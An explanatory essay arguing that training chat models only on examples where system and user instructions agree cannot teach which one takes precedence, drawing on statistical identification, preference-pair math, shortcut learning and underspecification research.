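# Why agreeing system and user instructions cannot teach a model which one takes precedence

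## How chat training presents system and user messages

A chat model is a language model that replies in conversation, and many of its conversations contain instructions from two parties. The operator of an application writes a *system message*, which usually comes first and sets how the model should behave, including what language to use, what to keep confidential, and what format the surrounding software expects. The person talking to the model writes the *user messages*, often without knowing that a system message exists. One reply can usually satisfy both parties, but when none can, the model should follow the system message.

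Models have to learn in training whether the system or user message takes precedence, and examples in which the two agree cannot teach them this. The rules "system message wins", "user wins" and "latest message wins" all lead to the same replies on such examples, so a model can match every reply and still learn the wrong rule. How far this argument applies depends on what text goes into the model, which part of that text is scored in training, and what counts as agreement.

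### One sequence of tokens

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, the words and pieces of words into which software cuts a text. Training for conversation doesn't change that. A chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* puts it in a guide for users of the company's software library. An application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, or assistant, which is the model itself) and some content. A *chat template* is the short piece of code that turns this list into a single sequence. For each message it typically writes a special token that opens the message, the name of the role, the text, and another special token that closes it. At the very end it opens an assistant message and leaves it empty, and the model carries on from there. (Without that last cue, Hugging Face warns, a model may continue the user's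 message when it should be answering it.)

Suppose an operator runs a reading service whose system message is "Answer in French." A user pastes in an English article and writes, "Summarise this article." The chat template puts a system marker before the operator's message and a user marker before the article and request, then adds an assistant marker at the end. The right reply is a summary in French. In a variant, the user instead writes, "Summarise this article in English."

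By strong convention, the system message comes first. The chapter on chat formats in the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* reserves the system role for the first message of a conversation, and its template raises an error unless every other message after that is from the user. As the conversation grows, the system message stays at the top and each new reply follows a new user turn. In ordinary chat data, then, the system message is nearly always the earliest message and the user message the most recent. Tool use loosens the pattern, because the output of a search or a program can land between the user's request and the reply. The technology doesn't require the pattern, and OpenAI (2025), in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, lets developers send developer, user and assistant messages in any order.

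Role markers affect how well a model performs. Hugging Face compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which share the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct marks where a user message starts and ends, while Zephyr-7B has a separate token for each speaker, and Hugging Face notes that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong tokens. But a marker is a token like any other. In the format that OpenAI documents for its open gpt-oss models, every message opens with token number 200006, followed by the name of the role. Neither the number nor the name indicates the role's rank, so a model that treats one role as senior to another must have learned to do so in training.

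That format also reserves the system role for general settings such as the date and the amount of reasoning. It puts the operator's instructions in a *developer message*, which OpenAI notes is what most people mean by a system prompt. The operator's text still comes before the user's.

### What the training scores

Two kinds of example do much of the work of turning a base model into a chat model. A *demonstration* is a conversation together with a reply for the model to imitate. Training on it lowers a loss, a number that is large when the model finds the reply improbable. *How Far Can Camels Go* (2023), a study of instruction training on open data, uses a loss that comes to

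$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j \in R} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

Here $t_j$ is the $j$-th token of the conversation, $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to it given all earlier tokens, and $R$ is the set of token positions in the assistant's replies. The model's input includes the system and user messages, but the sum covers only the tokens in the assistant's replies.

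In the French example, if the model gives the first token of the French summary a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the loss. A model that ignores the system message and is about to answer in English might give the same token a probability of one in a hundred, which adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and one way to reduce it is to make the model's choice of language depend on the words "Answer in French."

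Developers differ slightly in which parts of a conversation they score, meaning include in the loss. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* describes software for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on demonstrations. By default, the software scores only the completion when the data are pairs of prompt and completion. For data stored as conversations, developers must turn on an option to score only the assistant's messages. The RLHF Book explains that in longer conversations, some developers score every assistant turn and others only the last. None of these choices adds a label showing which instruction the reply obeyed. The system message affects the loss only to the extent that it makes the tokens of the French summary easier to predict. Scoring the prompt as well trains the model to predict what operators and users write, which is a different skill.

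A *preference pair* consists of one prompt and two replies, one chosen and one rejected. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documents a common way of using such pairs, direct preference optimization, whose loss can be written as

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y^+) - d(y^-)]\big), \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The prompt $x$ contains the system and user messages, $y^+$ is the chosen reply, and $y^-$ is the rejected one. $d(y)$ measures how much more probable a reply $y$ is under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, than under a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which by default is the model before this stage of training. $\sigma$ maps the difference between $d(y^+)$ and $d(y^-)$ to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference affects training. The loss falls as this difference grows,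 and Hugging Face says that in practice this mostly happens by making the rejected reply less probable.

A preference pair can therefore single out a particular fault. Suppose the system message asks for French. If the chosen reply is a French summary and the rejected one is an English summary, the pair directly penalises ignoring the system message. If both are in French and one merely reads better, the pair carries no information about which language to use. In both cases the model learns from the difference between two replies to the same prompt, and the mix of instructions in that prompt limits what the difference can be about.

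### The order that developers intend

The intended priority is usually called the instruction hierarchy, a name from *The Instruction Hierarchy* by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024). They argued that models of the time often gave an operator's system message no more weight than text from untrusted strangers, and they proposed ranking system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. OpenAI has since put the developer role between system and user. In *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), OpenAI ranks the roles, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and tool, and the model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only when it does not conflict with a higher one.

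Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper that presents a set of conflict examples for training, turn this order into an exact procedure. They treat an instruction as a constraint, meaning the set of replies that would satisfy it. Let $A_0$ be the set of all possible replies. Take the roles from the highest to the lowest, and let $C_k$ be the set of replies that the $k$-th role's instructions allow. The set of acceptable replies after that role is then

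$$A_k = A_{k-1} \cap C_k \ \text{ when the two sets share a reply, and } \ A_k = A_{k-1} \ \text{ when they share none.}$$

The instructions from each role in turn narrow the set of acceptable replies, and the procedure skips any role whose instructions would leave no acceptable reply. In the running example, the system message limits the replies to French ones, and the request for a summary then limits them to French summaries.

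In the variant, the user's set contains only English summaries. It doesn't overlap with the set of French replies, so the procedure skips it and stops at "all French replies". Taken literally, this would allow a recipe written in French, though everyone involved surely wants a French summary. This happens because the formula has one set per role, so it discards the request for a summary along with the request for English. OpenAI's Model Spec avoids the problem by giving each *instruction* a level of authority. If "summarise" and "in English" count as two instructions, the first survives, the second is overridden, and a French summary is again the right reply.

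The versions also differ in smaller ways. OpenAI gives tool outputs no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants them some, whereas under the formula a model would follow any tool instruction that fit the higher-level ones. Under the Model Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level if the two conflict, so a user who asks for a short summary and then a long one should get the long one. "The latest message wins" is therefore the correct rule between two messages from the same user, but not between an operator and a user. All the versions rank the operator above the user.

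Two instructions are *compatible* if at least one reply satisfies both, meaning their sets overlap, and they *conflict* if no reply does. A *precedence rule* has the model follow both instructions when they are compatible and determines which one it follows when they conflict. The procedure above is one such rule. It becomes "user wins" if it starts from the user's instruction, and "latest message wins" if it starts from the last message and works backwards.

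Compatibility in this sense covers some pairs that look like conflicts. In an example that Guo and colleagues print in their appendix, the system message bans the word "pixel" and the user asks for a definition of it. A reply can explain what a "picture element" is and never use the banned word, so the two instructions are compatible, if awkward. (The sample reply very nearly manages it, and then mentions "pixels per inch". A slip like that is a failure to follow an instruction, and has no bearing on which instruction ranks higher.)

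Wallace and colleagues divide users' instructions into *aligned* and *misaligned*. If the system message sets up a car-salesman bot, a request to speak Spanish is aligned and the bot should comply. But they count a request to explain the Navier–Stokes equation, from fluid dynamics, as misaligned, although it contradicts nothing in the words "you are a car salesman bot". It conflicts with the system message only if the operator meant the bot to talk only about cars. That intent matters under OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, which has models give priority to both the letter and the spirit of higher-authority instructions. The same pair of messages can therefore be compatible on one reading and in conflict on another, so a training data set may contain conflicts that nobody meant to put there.

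### Agreement, fit and conflict

An operator's and a user's instructions can stand to each other in three ways, and each teaches a model something different.

The system and user messages may ask for the same thing. For example, the system message might be "Answer in French" and the user message "Summarise this article in French." A French summary is correct, but a model that ignored the system message would also produce one. Similarly, if the user writes in French about a French article, the reply would probably be in French regardless of the system message. Such examples are weak evidence that system messages matter at all.

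The system and user messages may contain different instructions that fit together, as in the original example, where the operator chooses the language and the user chooses the task. A model that ignores the system message will tend to answer an English request in English, so its loss on the French summary will be high. The loss will also be high if the model ignores the user's message, because only that message contains the request for a summary. Wallace and colleagues deliberately produced examples like this. They split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, put the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to give the reply that the whole request would have received.

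System and user messages may also conflict, as when the system message says to reply in French and the user asks for a summary in English. This assumes the operator wants the whole reply in French; some operators might accept both languages side by side. OpenAI gives a more realistic example, in which a developer sets up a maths tutor that must not give away answers, and a user asks it to solve $x^2 + 2x + 1 = 0$ and give just the answer. Replying "$x = -1$" would obey the user but not the developer. To obey the developer, the model could instead factor the left side and ask the user what value of $x$ makes it zero.

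Some training examples combine a system message that sets the language of the reply with a user message that sets the task. These examples encourage a model to follow system messages, and a developer who tested it on similar conversations would see it do so reliably. But the two messages don't conflict in any of these conversations, so the model can learn to follow system messages without learning that they take precedence over user messages.

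## Why agreeing examples fit several precedence rules equally well

The argument that compatible examples cannot show a model which instruction takes precedence assumes that every precedence rule permits the same replies when the instructions are compatible, that the model's choice among those replies doesn't depend on the rule, and that the training data contain no conflicting instructions. Real training data can violate each assumption, so it matters how much of the conclusion still holds when they do.

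### The same replies in either order

Let $S$ be the set of replies that satisfy the system message and $U$ the set that satisfy the user message. With two messages, the procedure of Guo and colleagues gives these sets of permitted replies under "system wins" and "user wins":

$$A_{\text{system}} = \begin{cases} S \cap U & \text{if the sets overlap} \\ S & \text{if they do not} \end{cases} \qquad A_{\text{user}} = \begin{cases} U \cap S & \text{if the sets overlap} \\ U & \text{if they do not} \end{cases}$$

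The upper lines are identical because the overlap of two sets doesn't depend on which set comes first. When the operator writes "Answer in French" and the user writes "Summarise this article", a model can start with all French replies and keep the summaries, or start with all summaries and keep the French ones. Either way, it ends up with French summaries. "Latest message wins" and "first message wins" also start from one of these two sets, so they give the same result. The rules differ only in the lower lines, which apply only when the instructions conflict.

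In longer conversations, instructions can be compatible in pairs but still conflict as a group. Suppose the operator allows at most ten words, and the user asks in one turn for three examples and in the next for at least five words per example. A reply can follow any two of these instructions but not all three, since three such examples take at least fifteen words. The order in which a model applies the instructions then determines which one it drops. The model follows the same instructions under every order only if a single reply can satisfy them all.

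Some instructions can also be partly followed. If an operator wants brief answers and a user wants a detailed explanation, a 150-word reply partly satisfies both, and its length is evidence of how much weight its writer gave to each. A developer sorting the data might well count this as agreement, but it is a mild conflict and carries some information about priority. Still, a compromise on length gives little guidance when one instruction asks for French and the other for English, since there may be no compromise between them.

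### Equal likelihoods, unchanged odds

A precedence rule yields a set of permitted replies, but not a probability for each of them. To compare rules by how well they fit the data, assume that the model picks a reply $y$ from the permitted set $A$ with probability $q(y \mid A)$, and that $q$ is the same under every rule. On a compatible prompt $A$ is also the same under every rule, so each rule gives the reply in the data the same probability. Bayes' theorem then says how a learner should revise its odds between two rules after data $D$:

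$$\frac{P(\text{system wins} \mid D)}{P(\text{user wins} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{system wins})}{P(D \mid \text{user wins})} \times \frac{P(\text{system wins})}{P(\text{user wins})}$$

The first fraction on the right is 1 for a single compatible example. For $n$ examples it is a product of $n$ ones, which is still 1. A learner that starts out three times as confident in "user wins" as in "system wins" will therefore still be three times as confident after any number of compatible examples.

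Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella (2020), in *Uncertain Identification*, prove a general version of this for economic models. In one of their labour market examples, the first model assumes that employers' demand for labour doesn't respond to wages, and the second assumes only that demand doesn't rise with wages and supply doesn't fall. Both models can produce exactly the same distributions of data. If they also share a prior over those distributions, the likelihoods cancel, so no data can change the two models' probabilities.

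The shared prior is a substantive condition that a learner of precedence rules might not meet. Suppose a learner assumes in advance that the system message has a 70% chance of winning conflicts if replies reliably respect it, but only a 30% chance if replies often overlook it. Compatible examples can show that replies do reliably respect it, which might raise the learner's confidence in "system wins" from 50% to 70%. Further examples would not raise it above 70%, because they are evidence only about reliability. The learner assumed the link from reliability to precedence before seeing any examples.

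Statisticians have argued about how much this matters. San Martin and Gonzalez (2010) quote Lindley's 1971 remark that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". This is true in that a learner with a proper prior can always calculate an answer. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, replies that there is no "Bayesian free lunch", since the learner's beliefs about some quantities will end up the same as they began. *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, gives an example in which a parameter between 0 and 1 has the same bell-shaped distribution before and after the data are taken into account, so an answer that looks reasonable comes entirely from the prior.

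These odds illustrate the tie but don't describe training, because neural networks don't apply Bayes' theorem. But if a training method uses the data only through the loss, and several rules give the same loss, something other than the data still has to determine which rule the model learns.

### Neither a shortage of data nor a lack of capacity

In statistical terms, a precedence rule is not *identifiable* from compatible conversations. A parameter is identifiable if different values of it always imply different distributions of data, which is roughly the definition that Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, reports as the agreed one. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the idea in economics, frames it as whether we would know the parameter if we knew the whole population from which the data come. Someone who had every possible compatible conversation,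 with the ideal reply to each, would still not know which message takes precedence when they conflict.

The textbook case is supply and demand. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, considers a market where economists observe only prices and quantities, the points where the supply and demand lines cross. Both lines shift from one period to the next for unobserved reasons. Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true equations, adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation, and presents the result as the demand equation. Every observation that satisfies the true equations also satisfies this false one. As long as the slopes have the expected signs, no amount of data can reveal the substitution.

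To distinguish this problem from that of small samples, Koopmans supposes that the economist already knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample could provide. The problem remains even then, but a different kind of variation helps. If rainfall affects the supply of a crop but not the demand for it, wet and dry years move the supply line while the demand line stays the same on average, so the crossing points trace out demand. This doesn't work if rainfall has no effect on supply. Conflicts between system and user instructions help in a similar way, by separating two influences that otherwise favor the same reply.

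A model could also fail to learn a rule because it can't represent that rule. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that separates this from ambiguity in the data. The researchers trained versions of the language model RoBERTa to sort sentences into two classes, with labels that fit both a grammatical feature and a superficial one. In one task, the main verb ended in "-ing" in exactly those sentences where "the" came before "a". In control tasks, where the labels fit only one feature, most of the models learned both kinds of feature nearly perfectly. On the ambiguous tasks, however, most tended to rely on the superficial feature. Only the model with by far the most pretraining leaned consistently towards the grammatical feature, and even that model often relied on the superficial one.

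So a model can fit the training data perfectly without using a rule it is able to represent. These classifiers were small by today's standards, but making them larger would not by itself have removed the ambiguity, because a larger model can represent at least as many rules that fit the same labels.

The three problems also have different symptoms. If the model has too little data, errors on new conversations of the same kind should shrink as the data grow. If it has too little capacity, the loss should stay high even on the training set. If the data don't identify the precedence rule, the loss can be low on both the training set and new conversations of the same kind, and nothing looks wrong until system and user instructions conflict.

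### No push towards either rule

A small calculation shows what training does when two rules tie. Imagine that a model follows "system wins" with probability $w$ and "user wins" the rest of the time. If the two rules give a certain token the probabilities $p_S$ and $p_U$, the model as a whole gives it

$$p = w\,p_S + (1-w)\,p_U, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial w} = \frac{p_S - p_U}{p}$$

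The derivative measures how quickly the token's log probability increases with $w$. In the compatible French example, both rules might give the first token of the French summary a probability of 0.3. The numerator is then zero for any value of $w$, so training does not change $w$.

Now suppose the user asks for a summary in English, but the demonstration follows the operator anyway. "System wins" might give the first French token a probability of 0.3, while "user wins" gives it 0.003. If $w$ starts at 0.5, then $p$ is 0.1515 and the derivative is about 1.96, so a training step increases $w$. If the demonstration were in English and the probabilities were swapped, the step would decrease $w$ by the same amount.

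No weight in a real network corresponds to $w$. Any balance between the rules would depend on many weights that also affect other behavior, so training on something unrelated could change it.

Compatible examples can also change $w$ if the model is better at carrying out one rule than the other. Suppose that early in training the part of the model that starts from the system message is still poor at summarising, so that $p_S$ is 0.2 and $p_U$ is 0.3 on the same correct token. At $w = 0.5$ the derivative is $-0.4$, so training shifts the balance towards the user. The effect fades once both parts can summarise, but nothing then moves $w$ back. Its final value would depend on which skill the model learned first, and that order has no bearing on whose instruction should take precedence in a conflict.

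### Preference pairs that fix only a sum

Something similar can happen when the training data are preference pairs. Let $\Delta_S$ measure how much better the chosen reply satisfies the system message than the rejected reply does, and let $\Delta_U$ do the same for the user message. A simple model of the preference is

$$P(\text{chosen reply preferred}) = \sigma(a\,\Delta_S + b\,\Delta_U)$$

Here $a$ is the weight on the operator's instruction and $b$ the weight on the user's. Suppose the operator asks for French, the user asks for a summary, the chosen reply is a French summary, and the rejected one is a recipe in English. The chosen reply follows both instructions and the rejected one follows neither, so set $\Delta_S = \Delta_U = 1$. The probability is then $\sigma(a+b)$. If all the pairs are like this one, the data can determine $a + b$ but not $a$ or $b$ separately.

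Suppose $a+b=4$. The weights $a$ and $b$ could be 3 and 1, 2 and 2, or 1 and 3, and the probability of preferring the French summary would be 0.98 in each case. In a conflict where one reply obeys the operator and the other obeys the user, $\Delta_S$ is 1 and $\Delta_U$ is $-1$, so the probability of preferring the operator's version is $\sigma(a-b)$, which is 0.88 for the first pair of weights, 0.50 for the second and 0.12 for the third.

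Lewbel lists this problem as perfect collinearity, in which two variables in a regression always move together and no analysis can divide the effect between them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from epidemics. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.5 with five infectious days gives growth of 0.3 a day, and so does a rate of 0.4 with ten days. D'Amour and colleagues show two such fits that match the early data identically but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. Which fit their training procedure returned depended on the starting value of $D$.

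Some pairs do separate the two differences, such as *goal-goal* conflicts, in which each message contains an instruction to process the other. In one pair from *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), the system instruction is to wrap the user's message in XML tags, while the user's instruction is to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The chosen reply follows the system instruction and the rejected reply follows the user's, so the pair bears on $a - b$.

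However, a compatible prompt doesn't guarantee that $\Delta_S$ equals $\Delta_U$. If the chosen reply is a French summary and the rejected one is an English summary, only the operator's instruction separates them, so the pair is evidence about $a$ alone. If the rejected reply is instead a French recipe, only the user's instruction separates them, and the pair is evidence about $b$ alone. With enough pairs of both kinds, a developer could work out both weights and use the formula to predict which instruction wins a conflict, so compatible prompts would seem to identify the precedence rule after all.

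This holds only if the same two weights also govern conflicts, which the formula assumes. The formula could include a third number $c$ that counts only when no reply can satisfy both messages, making the probability of siding with the operator in a conflict $\sigma(a - b + c)$. Compatible prompts contain no information about $c$, and adjusting $c$ can move that probability to any other value between 0 and 1. Lewbel uses the term "identification by functional form" for cases where the shape of the equation supplies what the data lack, and he warns that it generally requires strong modelling assumptions. A network might or might not extend its weights to conflicts in this additive way.

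Preference data can also reveal a priority by accident. Suppose both replies to the compatible prompt are bad, one a recipe in French and the other a summary in English. To choose between them, an annotator must decide whether the language or the task matters more. The set procedure can't make this choice because it rules out both replies, but the annotator's choice still separates $a$ from $b$. So a developer has to look at the replies as well as the prompts to know what a set of preference pairs can teach.

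### Two conflicts that separate four rules

Conflicts are therefore necessary, at least when a model learns from demonstrations. They may not be sufficient, because role and position go together in ordinary chats, where the system message comes before the user message. The table shows which message wins under each of four rules when one system message conflicts with one user message.

| Rule | System message first, user message last | User message first, system message last |
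|---|---|---|
| System wins | System | System |
| User wins | User | User |
| Latest message wins | User | System |
| First message wins | System | User |

No two rows are the same, so one conflict in each layout is enough, in principle, to tell all four rules apart. But ordinary chats have only the layout in the left-hand column, where "user wins" and "latest message wins" always pick the same message, as do "system wins" and "first message wins". A developer could add thousands of conflicts in this layout, with the system message winning every time, and the model could still learn to obey whichever message comes first.

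In ordinary conversations, a user's later request replaces an earlier one that contradicts it. This rules out the simplest form of "first message wins", in which a model always prefers the earlier of two messages. But a model could still give special rank to the opening message of a conversation and otherwise follow the latest. In the usual layout, where the system message comes first, such a model would be indistinguishable from one that had learned the intended rule.

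Some tests of instruction conflicts vary more than one cue. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes one called Control Illusion, which combines 100 tasks with six pairs of conflicting constraints. Each pair appears in both priority directions, making 1,200 prompts, and the test also uses three layouts of system and user text. Reversing the priority guards against another rule, missing from the table, in which the model favours one constraint regardless of priority. For example, a model that always prefers English would appear to follow the operator whenever the operator asked for English.

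### When a few conflicts slip in

The strict argument assumes that system and user instructions never conflict in the training data. Large data sets probably contain some conflicts, if only because operators leave some of their intentions unstated. A reasonable objection is that even a few conflicts might be enough to teach a model which one takes precedence.

Take 100,000 training examples and assume that 0.1% of them, or 100, contain a conflict in the usual layout. (That rate is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, not a measurement.) Let "system wins" give a probability of 0.9 to the reply that obeys the operator and 0.1 to the one that obeys the user, and let "user wins" do the reverse. Each conflict then moves the logarithm of the odds by

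$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

in favour of whichever rule it fits. The unit is the nat, the same unit as the loss when the logarithms are natural. The other 99,900 examples contribute nothing.

If 60 of the replies obey the operator and 40 obey the user, the net evidence is 20 conflicts, or 44 nats, in favour of "system wins", which multiplies the odds of that rule by more than $10^{19}$. If the replies split 50 to 50, the evidence favours neither rule. If 45 obey the operator and 55 obey the user, the net evidence is 22 nats in favour of "user wins", which multiplies the odds of the wrong rule by about 3.5 billion.

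So the objection has some force. For an ideal learner choosing between only these two rules, a hundred conflicts among a hundred thousand examples could be decisive. But they could favor either rule, and a change in 15 of the 100 replies is enough to turn 44 nats of evidence for the operator into 22 nats against. Unless the people who write the replies have clear instructions about priority, it's hard to see what would keep the evidence in the operator's favor. Some writers will overlook the system message, and others may think the user's instructions should take precedence.

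The 44 nats also flatter "system wins", because they compare it only with a rule that does even worse. Consider instead a model that sides with the operator 60% of the time. Its log likelihood on the 60/40 data is

$$60 \ln 0.6 + 40 \ln 0.4 \approx -67.3$$

"System wins", at 0.9, scores $-98.4$ and "user wins" $-142.4$. The 60% tendency scores 31 nats higher than the intended rule, but only 2 nats higher than a coin toss, which scores $-69.3$. These data best support a slight leaning towards the operator, and a model that fitted them well would disobey the operator in about four conflicts out of ten. We also cannot tell from the data whether the leaning is towards the system message or towards the first message, since all hundred conflicts have the same layout.

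Training pushes a model much harder to attend to system messages than to learn their precedence. Even if all 100 conflicts went the operator's way, a model that followed "user wins" would lose 2.2 nats on each, or 220 in total. That averages about 0.002 nats per example over the whole data set, or 0.0004 with the 60/40 split. Ignoring system messages altogether would add far more loss. In the French example, a model that was about to answer in English lost 3.9 nats more on the first token than one that gave the French token even odds. If one training example in ten had a system message like that, the added loss would average 0.39 nats per example, nearly 180 times as much as from following "user wins" when every conflict goes the operator's way.

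A small average loss doesn't make learning impossible. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a small share of their ambiguous examples with ones that fit the grammatical rule and contradicted the superficial one. In a task that set irregular past-tense verbs against capitalised titles, the most heavily pretrained model needed only 10 such examples in 10,000, the same 0.1% as above. Models with 100 million or a billion words of pretraining needed 1%, and one with a million words never adopted the grammatical rule. But all of the added examples supported the same rule. Accidental conflicts in chat data may not be so consistent, and examples that disagree with one another are much weaker evidence than the same number that agree.

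### Near ties

With a few consistent conflicts in the data, "system wins" and "user wins" no longer fit equally well, but the difference is so small that other influences on training could easily outweigh it. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The term covers both near ties like this one and exact ties, where the data cannot identify the rule even in principle.

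One of their experiments shows why an ordinary held-out test doesn't help. They built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure from genetic variants, many of which are so strongly correlated that one can stand in for another. The models differed only in which variant represented each correlated cluster. They did about equally well on new British patients, who resembled the training population. On patients outside that group, their accuracy varied far more, and accuracy on the first group poorly predicted accuracy on the second (rank correlation 0.135). Similarly, if a developer tests chat models on more conversations like those in training, a model that would follow the operator in a conflict can get the same score as one that would follow the user.

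D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a *structural* failure, where the training data reward the wrong behaviour. Their example is a system for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions that worried them. The ink was informative in the training images, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse. Chat data have the same problem if the replies follow the user in 55 out of 100 conflicts. A learner that favours the user has fitted those data correctly, and the remedy is to correct the replies. If the data contain no conflicts, or split them evenly, there is nothing to correct, and the remedy is to add information that the data lack.

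To find out which problem they have, developers can train the same model several times with different random seeds and test each copy on conflicts, as D'Amour and colleagues did with image classifiers and medical models. If the copies score similarly on ordinary conversations but resolve conflicts differently, the data don't determine which rule the model learns. Agreement between the copies doesn't show that the data do determine the rule, because all the copies might follow the user either because the data favour doing so or because they share a bias. D'Amour and colleagues therefore describe their method as conservative.

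## How a learner chooses among rules that fit equally well

Even when several precedence rules fit the data equally well, training produces one set of weights, and the resulting model will still give some reply when the system and user messages conflict. Which rule that reply follows depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some rules more often than others that fit the training data equally well. As Warstadt and colleagues note, infinitely many rules are consistent with any finite set of examples, so every learner needs such a bias.

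*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces inductive bias to several sources, including the network's architecture, its training data and its loss. For example, a convolutional image network has trouble using an object's location because it applies each small filter everywhere in the picture. The usual loss for classification tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple rule that works. Both effects influence which rule the network learns, though neither is visible in the training labels.

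### Shortcuts, overfitting and wrong labels

A *shortcut* is a rule that relies on a cue that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other data. In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classifies new pictures with the same arrangement. When the stars and moons can appear anywhere, its accuracy falls to chance because it learned to use location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons are smaller than the stars.

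A shortcut works on the training examples and on new examples of the same kind, and fails only when the two cues indicate different answers. Overfitting is a different problem, in which the rule works on the training examples but fails on new ones of the same kind, perhaps because the network has memorised individual pictures.

A shortcut also differs from a rule learned from wrong labels, such as demonstrations in which a chat model follows the user when system and user instructions conflict. Every label in the toy example was right.

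A chat model that learned "user wins" from conversations with compatible system and user instructions, all with ideal replies, would likewise have learned a shortcut. That rule is a shortcut only because developers want the system message to take precedence. If they wanted the user to take precedence, "system wins" would be the shortcut, and the training data would look the same.

### How predictive a cue is and how easily a network can use it

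*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) shows that how much a network relies on a cue depends on both the cue's *predictivity* and its *availability*. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input and use it.

To vary a cue's predictiveness and availability separately, the researchers generated artificial data with two hidden cues. They set how often each cue indicated the correct class, then made one cue more available by multiplying its signal. When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the stronger one. If the difference in strength was large enough, they relied on the stronger cue even when it was less predictive. In one such case, the stronger cue had 64 times the scale of the other and was right 85% of the time, compared with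 90% for the weaker cue. Deeper networks were more biased toward the stronger cue.

The same thing happened with pictures that each contained a circle and a square, whose colours indicated the class. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the class more accurately.

In compatible conversations, the system and user cues can predict the reply equally well, so differences in availability may decide which one the model relies on. We can see how in a linear model, which adds up weighted cues.

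### Two cues that always agree

Suppose that in every training conversation the system message and the user message ask for the same language, sometimes French and sometimes English. Let $z_S$ be $+1$ if the system message asks for French and $-1$ if it asks for English, and let $z_U$ do the same for the user message. The user cue reaches the model at twice the scale of the system cue, so the model computes the score

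$$f = w_S\,z_S + w_U\,(2z_U)$$

and replies in French if the score is positive and in English if it is negative. Training aims for a score of $+1$ on French replies and $-1$ on English ones. Because the two cues always agree, any pair of weights with $w_S + 2w_U = 1$ fits perfectly. This is the situation of the preference pairs that fixed only the sum of two weights, except that we can now ask which pair of weights training will return.

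A standard answer is the *smallest-norm* fit, the one with the lowest value of $w_S^2 + w_U^2$. Substituting $w_S = 1 - 2w_U$ gives

$$(1-2w_U)^2 + w_U^2 = 5w_U^2 - 4w_U + 1$$

which is lowest at $w_U = 0.4$, so $w_S = 0.2$. The system cue then contributes 0.2 to the score and the user cue contributes $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. If the operator asks for French and the user for English, the score is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, and the model replies in English. If they swap languages, the score is $+0.6$ and the model replies in French. The user wins every conflict, although the training data contain no conflicts and both cues predicted the reply perfectly.

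The difference in scale needn't be large. A cue's contribution grows with the square of its scale, because a stronger cue gets a larger weight, which then multiplies a larger number. If the user cue were only 10% stronger than the system cue, it would contribute 0.55 against 0.45, and the user would still win every conflict.

Gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights, can give this result without an explicit preference for a small norm. It changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, and every training input here is either $(1, 2)$ or $(-1, -2)$. If both weights start at zero and the loss is the squared error, they grow in the ratio 1 to 2 until the score is right, at 0.2 and 0.4.

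Different starting weights can lead to a different result. Suppose earlier training has left $w_S$ at 0.5 and $w_U$ at 0. The same training then moves the weights to 0.6 and 0.2, so the system cue contributes 0.6 and the user cue contributes 0.4. The model still fits the same data perfectly, but it has learned the opposite rule, under which the system message wins every conflict.

With equal scales and a start at zero, each cue contributes 0.5 and the score in a conflict is exactly zero, so any further cue can break the tie. Suppose the model also has a cue for the language requested in the latest message, at the same scale as the other two. All three cues agree in training, so each contributes one third. Although the training data contains no conflicts, the model has learned to resolve them in favor of the latest message, by two thirds to one third. The latest message is usually the user's,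 but the system message wins by the same margin if it comes last.

This example is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' report that linear models are relatively unbiased, because the cues in their study were noisy and sometimes disagreed. Each cue carried information that the other lacked, so the loss determined how much each should contribute. In that case, doubling a cue's scale halves its best weight and leaves its contribution unchanged. When two cues never disagree, the loss fixes only their total contribution, so scale can affect how that total is divided between them.

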